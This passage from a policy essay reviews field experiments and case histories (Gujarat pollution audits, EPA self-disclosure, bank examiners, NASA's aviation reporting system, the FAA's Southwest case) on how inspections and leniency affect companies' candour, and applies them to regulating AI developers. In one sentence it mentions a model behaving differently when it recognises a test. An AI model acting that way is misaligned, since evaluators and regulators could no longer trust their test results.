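- **Persistent redesign.** The company changes the conduct after each penalty and carries on.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these arise. Harmful conduct earns a company $1 million a month, the fine is $4 million and a redesign costs $2 million. If officials take 12 months to catch each version, a redesigned version earns $12 million and costs $6 million, including the fine, so the company keeps redesigning. If they take five months, the first version is still profitable, but a redesign would lose $1 million. If they take three months, even the first version loses money.

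In this example, cutting detection time from 12 months to eight only creates more work. The company still profits from redesigning, the harm continues without a break, and officials handle three cases every two years instead of two. Monitoring reduces harm only once detection takes less than six months. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold and warn that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion rather than deterrence. The threshold also falls if companies use AI to redesign more cheaply. At $500,000 per redesign, officials in the example would have to catch each version within four and a half months.

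Human reviewers can be another bottleneck. Suppose they can check 100 alerts a month. If a tool flags 20 real breaches and raises 80 false alarms in that time, they can confirm all 20 breaches. If a more sensitive tool flags 30 real breaches and raises 270 false alarms, they would confirm only about 10 breaches by checking alerts at random.

Evasion of this kind also happens outside models. In *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak used mystery shoppers to track vendors who hid their sales of Pacific hake, an overfished species, when a ban on selling it was enforced. Watching only the open stalls would have made the ban look more effective than it was.

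*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* separates detecting conduct from recognising it, and argues that success depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns. Learning inspections could help enforcement most here, because an official who understands why a feature is harmful should recognise its replacement sooner than one who knows only what the banned version looked like. The article also argues that frustration with case-by-case enforcement should not automatically lead to broad rules written in advance.

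### The value of waiting

In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem with writing rules early. While a technology is new, society can still change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution.

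Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping alternative technologies available, making systems less sensitive to mistakes, and making decisions easy to correct. For a regulator, this means that how hard a rule is to reverse matters as much as how likely it is to be wrong.

Suppose officials could write a rule today with a 40% chance of getting it badly wrong, and a bad rule would cost $100 million before they could replace it. A six-month study would cut that chance to 10%, reducing the expected cost of a bad rule by $30 million. Officials should compare this saving with the harm that today's rule would prevent during those six months, allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Waiting is worthwhile if that harm is below $5 million a month.

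Waiting can also make control more expensive, as Collingridge argued. If companies build products around the unregulated practice during the study, and changing them later costs an extra $12 million, the limit on monthly harm falls to $3 million. If a bad rule costs only $10 million because it is easy to fix, the study saves $3 million, and waiting makes sense only if the harm is below $500,000 a month, even without the cost of late changes. This favours acting early on rules that are easy to revise, such as a duty to keep test records, and studying longer before setting a detailed technical standard. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute, and some regulators reviewed companies' AI systems before issuing it.

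### When learning first is the wrong choice

Even an unlikely harm can outweigh the value of a study if the harm is severe. In the first version of the example, a rule that removed a 0.05% monthly chance of a $10 billion loss would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a month, so waiting would be no better than acting. If the loss were irreversible, officials would have reason to act at an even lower probability.

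Waiting to write a rule also makes little sense if officials won't learn much in the meantime. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy, where waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. Officials may learn quickly about a released AI product and slowly about a model that a developer keeps in-house, which would justify writing rules for the internal model earlier.

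Gans (2024) objects to delaying the technology itself. If regulators discover harms only through real use, delaying adoption also delays learning, so faster adoption may be better, especially if it can be reversed. This supports letting people use a product while officials study it, provided the officials can withdraw it, but not releasing a model whose weights anyone can copy, since nobody can recall the copies. A limited release is a compromise, which Anthropic tried in April 2026 by restricting access to its Claude Mythos model.

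*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) concludes that a regulator should be able to ban a product without proof of harm if the expected harm is very large, but not if it is moderate. It cites the US ban on thalidomide as a precaution that averted severe harm, and the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners as one that removed a product despite limited evidence of harm elsewhere.

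In their model, good decisions by a regulator can also discourage companies from investigating. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a company that investigates can only expose itself to a fine. If the regulator bans them, a company could avoid the ban by establishing how harmful its product is, but the fines that lead to the best regulatory decisions would take all of its profit. Figueroa and colleagues find that getting companies to investigate requires accepting some worse regulatory decisions, for instance by limiting fines when the expected harm is large. They assume that officials can't examine a product before it reaches the market, so testing before release would ease the problem.

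A regulator that waits for information can also reward companies for withholding it. If a rule would cost a developer $2 million a month and the developer can delay it by six months by staying silent, it saves $12 million. Officials can remove most of this reward by announcing a provisional rule that takes effect on a fixed date unless the evidence supports a better one. A developer that finds the provisional rule clumsy then has a reason to explain what would work instead, though it will probably choose evidence that favours a cheaper rule.

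## Field experiments and statistical studies of inspected companies

Researchers have tested parts of these models on factories, workplaces and banks, sometimes by persuading a regulator to choose some of its inspections at random. None of the studies below covered AI developers. Few measured candour directly, so any conclusion about candour depends heavily on what each study counted.

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Reported breaches are those in the official record. True breaches are all those that happened, whether or not anyone noticed. Regulator knowledge is how accurately officials understand a company, including facts that don't involve a breach. Suppose 100 factories commit 40 breaches a year and officials hear about 10 of them. After a reform, the factories commit 30 and officials hear about 24. Someone who looked only at the official record would think the reform had backfired,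 because reported breaches more than doubled. In fact, true breaches fell by a quarter, and the share officials knew about rose from 25% to 80%.

To tell these apart, researchers need a measurement that neither the company nor its usual inspector controls.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best measurements of this kind come from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they choose and pay. At the time of the study, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports so inaccurate that it barely reviewed them.

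Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and moved a random half of them to a different system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
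- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that had stayed on the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'. The auditors' reports also misled the regulator about clean plants. The engineers found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

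For all pollutants together, the new system had very different effects on the three outcomes.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported breaches: auditors' readings over the limit | 17% | 32% |
| True breaches: readings over the limit in a later independent survey | 43% | 40% |
| Gap in regulator knowledge: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The rows don't add up exactly because they use different sets of readings. The small fall in true breaches is within the margin of error, but average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, most of which presumably stayed above the limit, so even an accurate count of breaches would have missed most of the benefit.

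The plants that polluted most also risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or had its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants responded to better information because it could lead to penalties, so the experiment is not evidence that accurate reporting alone reduces an industry's pollution.

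Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so it is harder to know which part caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat visits did too, since auditors who had recently had their readings checked at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants.

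About three in ten plants in each group submitted no report, and the worst polluters may have been among them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had gone on longer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but they count only equipment in the cost of cutting pollution.

AI developers could easily end up with an arrangement like the one that failed in Gujarat. An outside evaluator that needs a developer's permission to examine its models has a reason to keep the developer happy, even if the developer doesn't pay it. It might soften its findings without inventing anything, for example by running only the standard tests and not asking for an extra month of testing.

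The engineers' visits to old-system plants were close to pure learning inspections. The researchers didn't pass those readings to the regulator, so a plant risked nothing by letting the engineers in. Even for plants under the new system, the summaries the regulator received after the first year weren't detailed enough to penalise any particular plant. These visits produced the most accurate picture of pollution that anyone had. But the engineers didn't need the plants to be candid, because they could put a probe in the chimney. An official who wants to know why a safety test is unreliable may have no way to find out except by asking the developer.

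### What an extra visit changes

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and the same colleagues also tested whether the Gujarat regulator should inspect more often. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the regulator was already sending its inspectors to the worst plants. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. In simulations, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment rather than a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it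 is less certain than the finding about compliance.

In a 2014 draft of the study, plants that received the extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking a pollution standard, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. A regulator that reported its citations to the legislature would have looked far more effective than it was.

These results are evidence against spreading inspectors evenly, but not necessarily against inspecting to learn. Duflo and colleagues valued a visit by the pollution it prevented, and a random visit that corrects an official's mistaken view of a plant may bring benefits only later. Officials targeted plants better than a lottery would have, but that is a low standard. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

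Random inspections did much better in California. Most studies of workplace inspections have trouble finding a fair comparison because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents. Suppose a factory averages five injuries a year, has ten in a bad year and is then inspected. If injuries return to five, the inspection seems to have halved them even if it had no effect. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that the usual statistical corrections can still give highly inaccurate results.

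California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which removes this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the employers' chance of staying in business.

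This is good evidence that enforcement inspections can prevent harm, and it doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectors recorded. It is less useful for deciding how an inspector should behave. Managers may have fixed hazards because they feared a fine, which would favour a threatening inspector, or because an inspector pointed out a hazard they had never noticed, which would favour a knowledgeable one. The results also don't show what the inspectors learned.

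*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes a smaller experiment in Norway that used random assignment to study self-reporting, audit frequency and the effect of being audited. Announcing more frequent audits did not change compliance, but companies complied substantially better after being audited, which may help explain why visits work.

In the economic models, a company responds as soon as it believes that the chance of detection has risen. The Norwegian companies may not have believed the announcement, or they may have learned from the auditor what the rules required. The sample was also small, so the announcement could have had a modest effect that Telle couldn't detect. Still, a regulator that plans to influence companies by announcing tougher oversight shouldn't expect them to change much until its staff visit.

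Telle also found more violations in on-site audits than in companies' audits of themselves, and interpreted the gap as evasion. Some of it may have been ignorance, since a company's own staff can miss a violation that a trained inspector would spot. In either case, officials could use the gap to adjust the reports from companies they hadn't visited. If companies reported an average of one violation each and inspectors found an average of three per company in a random sample, officials could estimate that self-reports captured about a third of what an inspection would. The share of all violations captured would be lower, because inspectors also miss some.

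### Companies that report themselves

The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, a leniency scheme for companies that find and report their own violations. If a company meets all the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the violation. If the company meets every condition except having found the violation through systematic auditing, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. In both cases, the agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. In 2000, it extended the disclosure deadline from 10 days to 21.

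The company also has to come forward before an inspection, a complaint or a lawsuit would probably have exposed the violation. This condition prevents companies from waiting to confess until an inspector arrives. It also means a company can lose leniency if it takes too long to decide whether it has broken a rule.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, used data on companies that had used the policy to study what made a facility likely to do so. Facilities disclosed violations more often if they had recently experienced one of several kinds of enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Both results fit the self-reporting model, in which companies are more likely to report when enforcement raises the risk of staying silent or immunity lowers the risk of confessing.

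This suggests that a regulator should use both threats and promises. It only weakly supports offering immunity without enforcement, because every facility in the data faced an agency that could inspect and fine it.

The effect of enforcement is also less certain than the effect of a randomised treatment. Officials choose whom to inspect, and they tend to choose facilities with problems, which have more to disclose. A recent inspection might also have taught the staff to recognise violations they had been overlooking. Statistical controls can make these explanations less likely but can't rule them out.

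The count of disclosures has another weakness as a measure of candour, because nobody knows how many violations companies found and didn't disclose. Suppose facilities with recent enforcement know about 20 violations and disclose four, while the others know about four and disclose two. The first group has disclosed twice as many violations but a much smaller share of those it knew about, and the data would show only the number disclosed.

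Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies chose to disclose under the policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA detected itself. This may be because companies that audit themselves carefully have fewer serious violations, or because companies disclosed small violations and hid large ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had predicted. Either way, an agency that relied on these disclosures would have learned little about the worst problems in the industries it regulated.

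In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) followed companies after they had reported their own violations. They found that regulators treated a disclosure as a sign that the company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. This seems to have been justified on average, since companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Less scrutiny afterwards benefits a company that worries about what officials will do with its admission, and may partly offset the burden of any tighter rules.

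In Toffel and Short's 2008 working paper, facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no such evidence among those with worse records. A regulator would therefore be wrong to inspect facilities with worse records less often just because they reported their own violations.

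Less scrutiny also makes the improvement in compliance harder to interpret, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often. The fall in toxic releases is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how often inspectors visit. Still, facilities willing to disclose their violations may have already decided to clean up, and would then have improved without the policy.

Threats may also work better for getting a confession than for getting a company to change. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes another study by Short and Toffel, in which companies kept their promises to police themselves mainly because regulators kept watching them, and less because of explicit threats. But James Salzman, a law professor quoted in the article, points to a lot of evidence that large sanctions improve compliance. Officials should probably keep checking on a company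 after it makes a commitment, but avoid using threats to get that commitment.

### Banks under strict and lenient examiners

Banks resemble frontier developers more closely than textile plants do. Bank supervisors have continuing access to non-public information. The most important fact about a bank is how many of its loans will go unpaid, which is partly a matter of judgement. The bank knows its borrowers better than any examiner does, and can put off admitting that a loan has gone bad.

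In the United States, many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a schedule set by law. A bank can't choose the friendlier examiner, and whose turn it is doesn't depend on how the bank is doing. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) used this rotation to compare the same bank under federal and state examiners.

Federal examiners lowered a bank's supervisory rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied the same rules. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more non-performing loans (those whose borrowers have stopped paying or probably will), more late payments and lower profits. A change of examiner doesn't make borrowers stop paying, so the increase in reported problem loans probably came largely from banks admitting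 to existing losses.

The banks' accounts looked worse, and were probably more accurate, under the stricter federal examiners, which counts against the idea that companies are more open with a gentle regulator. But the state examiners were still enforcers, though lenient ones, and had not promised to use the information only for learning. A bank that told them about a bad loan might still suffer for it. The federal examiners may also have obtained the extra admissions by going through loan files and insisting on changes, which would improve the regulator's knowledge without making the bank any more candid.

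Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures and more problem banks in states with more lenient supervision. This is weaker evidence than the rotation, because states differ in their economies as well as their examiners. Banks under federal examiners reported higher capital relative to their risks, which suggests they changed how they operated as well as what they reported.

Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) looked for dishonest accounts more directly in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*. They measured how strictly each regulator enforced capital rules, then checked how often it made banks correct their regular financial reports. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the data covered American commercial banks from 2001 to 2010, and the researchers concentrated on errors that overstated a bank's capital.

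Strict regulators were more likely to force a correction, particularly in the run-up to a downturn and at banks with riskier assets. Hidden losses do the most damage then and there, so the timing of corrections matters as much as the total. The finding also goes against the worry that regulators will stop insisting on honest accounts when they might cause a panic.

A forced correction requires a false report and an official who challenges it. If one regulator forces 10 corrections and another forces five, the first might be better at finding errors, or its banks might make more of them. If strictness eventually persuaded every bank to report accurately, the number of corrections would fall to zero. Costello and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that strict regulators correct false reports than that they lead banks to report accurately in the first place.

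Evidence from Italy comes closer to showing that banks had been hiding losses. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied unexpected on-site inspections of banks chosen almost at random. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing. The researchers infer that banks tend to understate their losses unless someone checks, and that they keep lending to struggling companies to avoid admitting that earlier loans have failed. The inspected banks temporarily cut their lending after the reclassification.

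As in Gujarat, the official figures got worse because they became more accurate. The surprise probably helped, because an Italian bank that receives an unexpected visit has to show its files as they are, while American banks know roughly when the federal examiners will arrive and can prepare.

Officials can sometimes supervise companies without visiting them. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, uses data from the Central Bank of Brazil, whose supervisors use software to help monitor banks. When supervisors acted on what the software found, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risks they had reported and lent more cautiously to weak companies. An AI regulator could copy this only if it already received detailed, comparable data from every developer, which is much more than a periodic summary of risks.

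The comparison most relevant to thematic reviews comes from the European Central Bank. Demartis (2026) compared two ways of supervising large euro-area banks' commercial property loans between 2020 and 2024. On-site inspections closely examined the risks and internal controls of selected banks, while targeted reviews were less intrusive and surveyed risk management across many banks. The outcome measured was the coverage ratio, which rises when a bank sets aside more money to absorb loan losses.

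On-site inspections led to lasting increases in the ratio, while targeted reviews had an immediate effect that soon faded. Supervisors may have sent inspectors to banks that were about to need larger reserves anyway, and comparing changes over time removes only part of that problem. But the difference between the two methods is plausible, because a bank that has answered a questionnaire can return to its old practices more easily than one whose controls an inspector has examined in detail.

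The ratio doesn't measure what the supervisors learned. A targeted review could show them that half the banks use the same weak method to value offices, even if every bank's reserves were back to their old level a year later. A regulator preparing a rule on valuation might prefer that finding to a lasting improvement at three banks.

### When there is no limit to measure

The dust limit in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers using the same equipment should get similar readings. Most of the findings above depend on a similarly clear rule or measurement. Without a legal limit and a repeatable measurement, Duflo and colleagues couldn't have identified false reports or paid auditors for accuracy. Telle's comparison of self-audits with inspections requires agreement on what counts as a violation. A company can use the EPA's policy only if it has broken a rule,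 and a forced correction requires an accounting standard.

The California result depends less on rules, because an injury is harmful whether or not the employer broke a rule. The same is true of the fall in toxic releases at self-policing facilities. Banking is somewhere in between, because non-performing loans have definitions but someone still has to judge whether a borrower will pay. Federal and state examiners reached different conclusions about the same banks.

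Some facts about AI models can be checked in much the same way as the dust readings. If a developer reports its model's score on a fixed test, officials with access to the model could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did. They could also check incident logs, or the share of code changes that a person reviewed. For facts like these, it is reasonable to hope for a large reduction in false reports, like the one in Gujarat. It would be optimistic to expect the same for a question such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because two honest evaluators could disagree about the answer and officials would struggle to design an accuracy bonus for it.

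The findings about incentives and attention should depend less on exact measurement. An evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient even when the subject of the evaluation is vague, and a visit may change a company's behaviour more than an announcement does. But the evidence that pressure produces disclosure is about breaches of existing rules. None of these studies counted unfavourable facts that a company volunteered when no rule covered them.

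An AI regulator could test whether developers disclose more problems when their answers can't be used to penalize them. There are too few frontier developers to assign half of them to each kind of inspection, but officials could assign topics instead. They might ask every developer about 20 safety practices and make a legally binding promise not to use the answers on 10 of them, chosen at random for each company, to impose penalties. After a year or two of incidents and outside tests, they could compare the share of known problems that companies had volunteered with and without the promise. Companies would probably keep their answers consistent across topics, which would make the promise look less effective than it was.

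## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

American pilots have had a binding promise of this kind since 1979. If a pilot reports a mistake to an office at NASA, the US space agency, the aviation regulator may not use the report to punish them. The promise was not randomly assigned, so its effect is harder to isolate than in a field experiment. But it has lasted long enough to show what keeps people reporting and how poorly the number of reports measures the number of faults.

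### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

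The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them, and offered a limited waiver of discipline. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, recalls that many in aviation still had misgivings about confessing to the agency that enforced the rules. Within a year, the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA couldn't penalise anyone, and it wanted the data for its own research on human error. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) explained that a third party would better protect reporters' anonymity and so bring in more information.

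In the economic model of a broken promise, a company reports its own violation only if it thinks the regulator is less likely to use the report against the company than to discover the violation anyway. Moving the reports to NASA made this misuse much less likely, because the FAA doesn't receive them. The FAA still helps fund the system, but NASA pays for the director to keep the system independent (NASA 2017).

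The Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report in these steps, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened. A strip at the top of the form holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the name attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it, also with the name, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, whose reports the law keeps out of lawsuits for damages.
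3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. Reynard notes that analysts may not contact anyone else to check the story.
5. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
6. Analysts remove the names of people, companies and aircraft, and add the reports they selected for full analysis to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

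The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. Second, if the FAA hears about the same event from someone else, such as a controller who saw the plane at the wrong altitude, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must not have been found in violation by the FAA during the previous five years, and must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have known about it.

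This is a better offer than a reduced fine. Suppose a pilot expects a 60-day suspension if caught and thinks there is a 10% chance that a controller will report the error. Filing a report cuts the expected suspension from six days to zero without making detection more likely. The offer also makes the reports harder to interpret, because people have the most reason to file when they think somebody else noticed the error.

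The original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident, so a co-pilot's report could protect the captain. The FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a period of controversy, and in the same year turned its promise not to use the reports into a regulation. Reynard, who directed the system, thinks the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the programme. He considers the ban on using reports essential, but thinks a system could succeed without the waiver.

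The promise appears to have held. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

### What two million reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now usually gets more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. When the total was about 297,000, Reynard wrote that people had admitted human error in more than 70% of the reports. They were reporting voluntarily to the government, so this is probably the best evidence of candour from the industries in this section.

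The reports also reveal problems that aren't violations. In 2023, NASA passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings and signs at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the official standard but that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would repaint an "X", make it larger and move it closer to the runway. An inspector checking for violations would have had no reason to object to the old "X".

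The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of faults, because it also depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many flights.

People tend to see good news in the number of voluntary safety reports whether it rises or falls. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed a surge in 2023. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) reports that submissions to a separate voluntary scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. It suggests seasonal effects and improved safety as possible reasons, but acknowledges that people might be reporting less.

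The mix of people who report can also mislead. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260. Mechanics may make fewer mistakes, or they may be less likely to notice or report them. Only a random sample could settle this. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) makes the same point about any survey of aviation safety. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. A regulator can therefore use them to learn that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is.

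### Southwest Airlines and the cracked fuselages

The FAA also runs the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for airlines that discover their own violations. An airline that reports a violation directly to the FAA avoids a penalty if it fixes the underlying problem. The FAA knows which airline reported the violation, so it can check the fix, but checking takes staff time.

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight, killing one person. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes what happened when Southwest Airlines failed to do so:

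- On 14 March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed inspections on 46 planes. It told an FAA maintenance inspector the next day.
- FAA rules required the planes to stay on the ground. The inspector let them fly and encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty.
- On 19 March, the FAA accepted the disclosure. Southwest stated that it was now in compliance, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected plane.
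- The planes in fact kept flying. In the eight days after Southwest first told the inspector, they made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. Some stopped at airports where Southwest could have inspected them.
- When Southwest finally inspected the planes, it found cracks in five.

Southwest volunteered the breach within a day, but its formal statement about the remedy was false. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also told Congress that, according to Southwest officials, the inspector had given them verbal permission to keep flying the planes. So the inspector knew what was going on, but the manager of his office didn't grasp how serious it was. The programme let one inspector accept and close a disclosure without anyone else reading it.

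The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had previously worked for that inspector at the FAA, and had joined the airline only two weeks after leaving the agency. Two other FAA inspectors eventually exposed the case. One of them had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003, and the FAA took him off oversight of the airline for five months after an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated.

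The programme promised only to waive penalties, so the inspector could have grounded all 46 planes without breaking that promise. The leniency did more damage over time. Southwest violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008, and the FAA kept accepting its disclosures without checking whether the airline had fixed the cause. At the time of the disclosure, FAA inspectors had also not completed 21 key inspections at Southwest for at least five years, so the FAA had little independent information to check what the airline told it.

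The Inspector General wanted a second official to review each disclosure, and wanted inspectors to confirm that an airline had fixed the cause of a violation before they accepted another disclosure of the same kind. The FAA agreed to both but refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines.

The Southwest case shows that a regulator can receive a candid report and still do nothing useful with it. It doesn't show how often the programme failed. Investigators looked closely at Southwest because whistleblowers complained, and a disclosure that led to a prompt repair would have attracted no attention.

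### From penalties to correction

In 2015, the FAA adopted what it now calls the Compliance Program. Under it, inspectors should respond to an honest mistake with counselling, training or a change in procedures, if the person or company is willing and able to comply. The FAA still penalises intentional or reckless conduct, among other cases. One reason for this approach, according to the FAA's *Compliance Program*, is that enforcement "can inhibit the open exchange of information with industry".

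An FAA official quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* said the agency had previously protected people who took part in voluntary schemes, and that the new policy "extends that protection to all industry stakeholders". This makes it safer to talk to an inspector, but it could also discourage companies from disclosing their own mistakes. In the self-reporting model, a company reports a mistake because it expects more lenient treatment than if it were caught. If an inspector who finds the same mistake will also respond with counselling, the company gains less by reporting it first.

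The inspectors did change their behaviour. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that the FAA's largest inspection office closed 4,998 enforcement actions in 2012 and 881 in 2019. Across the agency, most of the decline was in warning letters and similar measures, which fell from more than 6,000 a year to under 2,000. Fines and suspensions became only slightly less common. The median fine stayed at roughly $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90.

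GAO had much more trouble finding out whether the policy worked. The FAA had set two goals, better safety and a more open exchange of data, but had no agency-wide plan to evaluate either. Of the eight offices involved, three had begun their own evaluations, two intended to, and three had no plans to do so. One of those last three said it had not been told to evaluate the policy, and another said it already understood the benefits.

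GAO heard opinions and anecdotes rather than measurements. Officials in four of seven field offices said information flowed more freely, and eight of 13 industry groups and other organisations thought the programme was effective. The best example was an airline that reported many cases of mechanics fitting the wrong parts. The FAA and the airline traced some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue, and the airline has since reported fewer such errors. This is plausible evidence of candour, but it comes from people who had reasons to like the policy, and the drop could again mean that the airline was reporting a smaller share of its errors.

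There were bad examples as well. A maintenance contractor for another airline went 20 months without completing required inspections, and FAA inspectors responded only with compliance actions. *Audit Reports* summarises a 2020 finding that again involved Southwest, which had made more than 150,000 flights on second-hand planes that didn't meet US standards. The FAA had accepted the airline's argument that the risk was low.

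The FAA has since improved its record-keeping. GAO closed its recommendation in May 2025, noting that the agency had carried out annual internal assessments for four years. Those assessments use measures such as whether companies correct the violations inspectors find, but they don't show how many known problems companies leave unreported.

The policy is also easier to withdraw than the protection for NASA reports. A regulation prevents the FAA from using those reports, but the Compliance Program rests on an internal order without the force of law. After a near-collision in Chicago in 2025, the Transportation Secretary said that pilots who disobey controllers should lose their licences. *Will The FAA Reverse Its Compliance Philosophy?*, a lawyer's column in Aviation Week, took the remark as a sign that the policy might not last. The FAA has already become stricter with drone operators. In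 January 2026 it told staff that they must take enforcement action against drone operations that endanger the public, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026).

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

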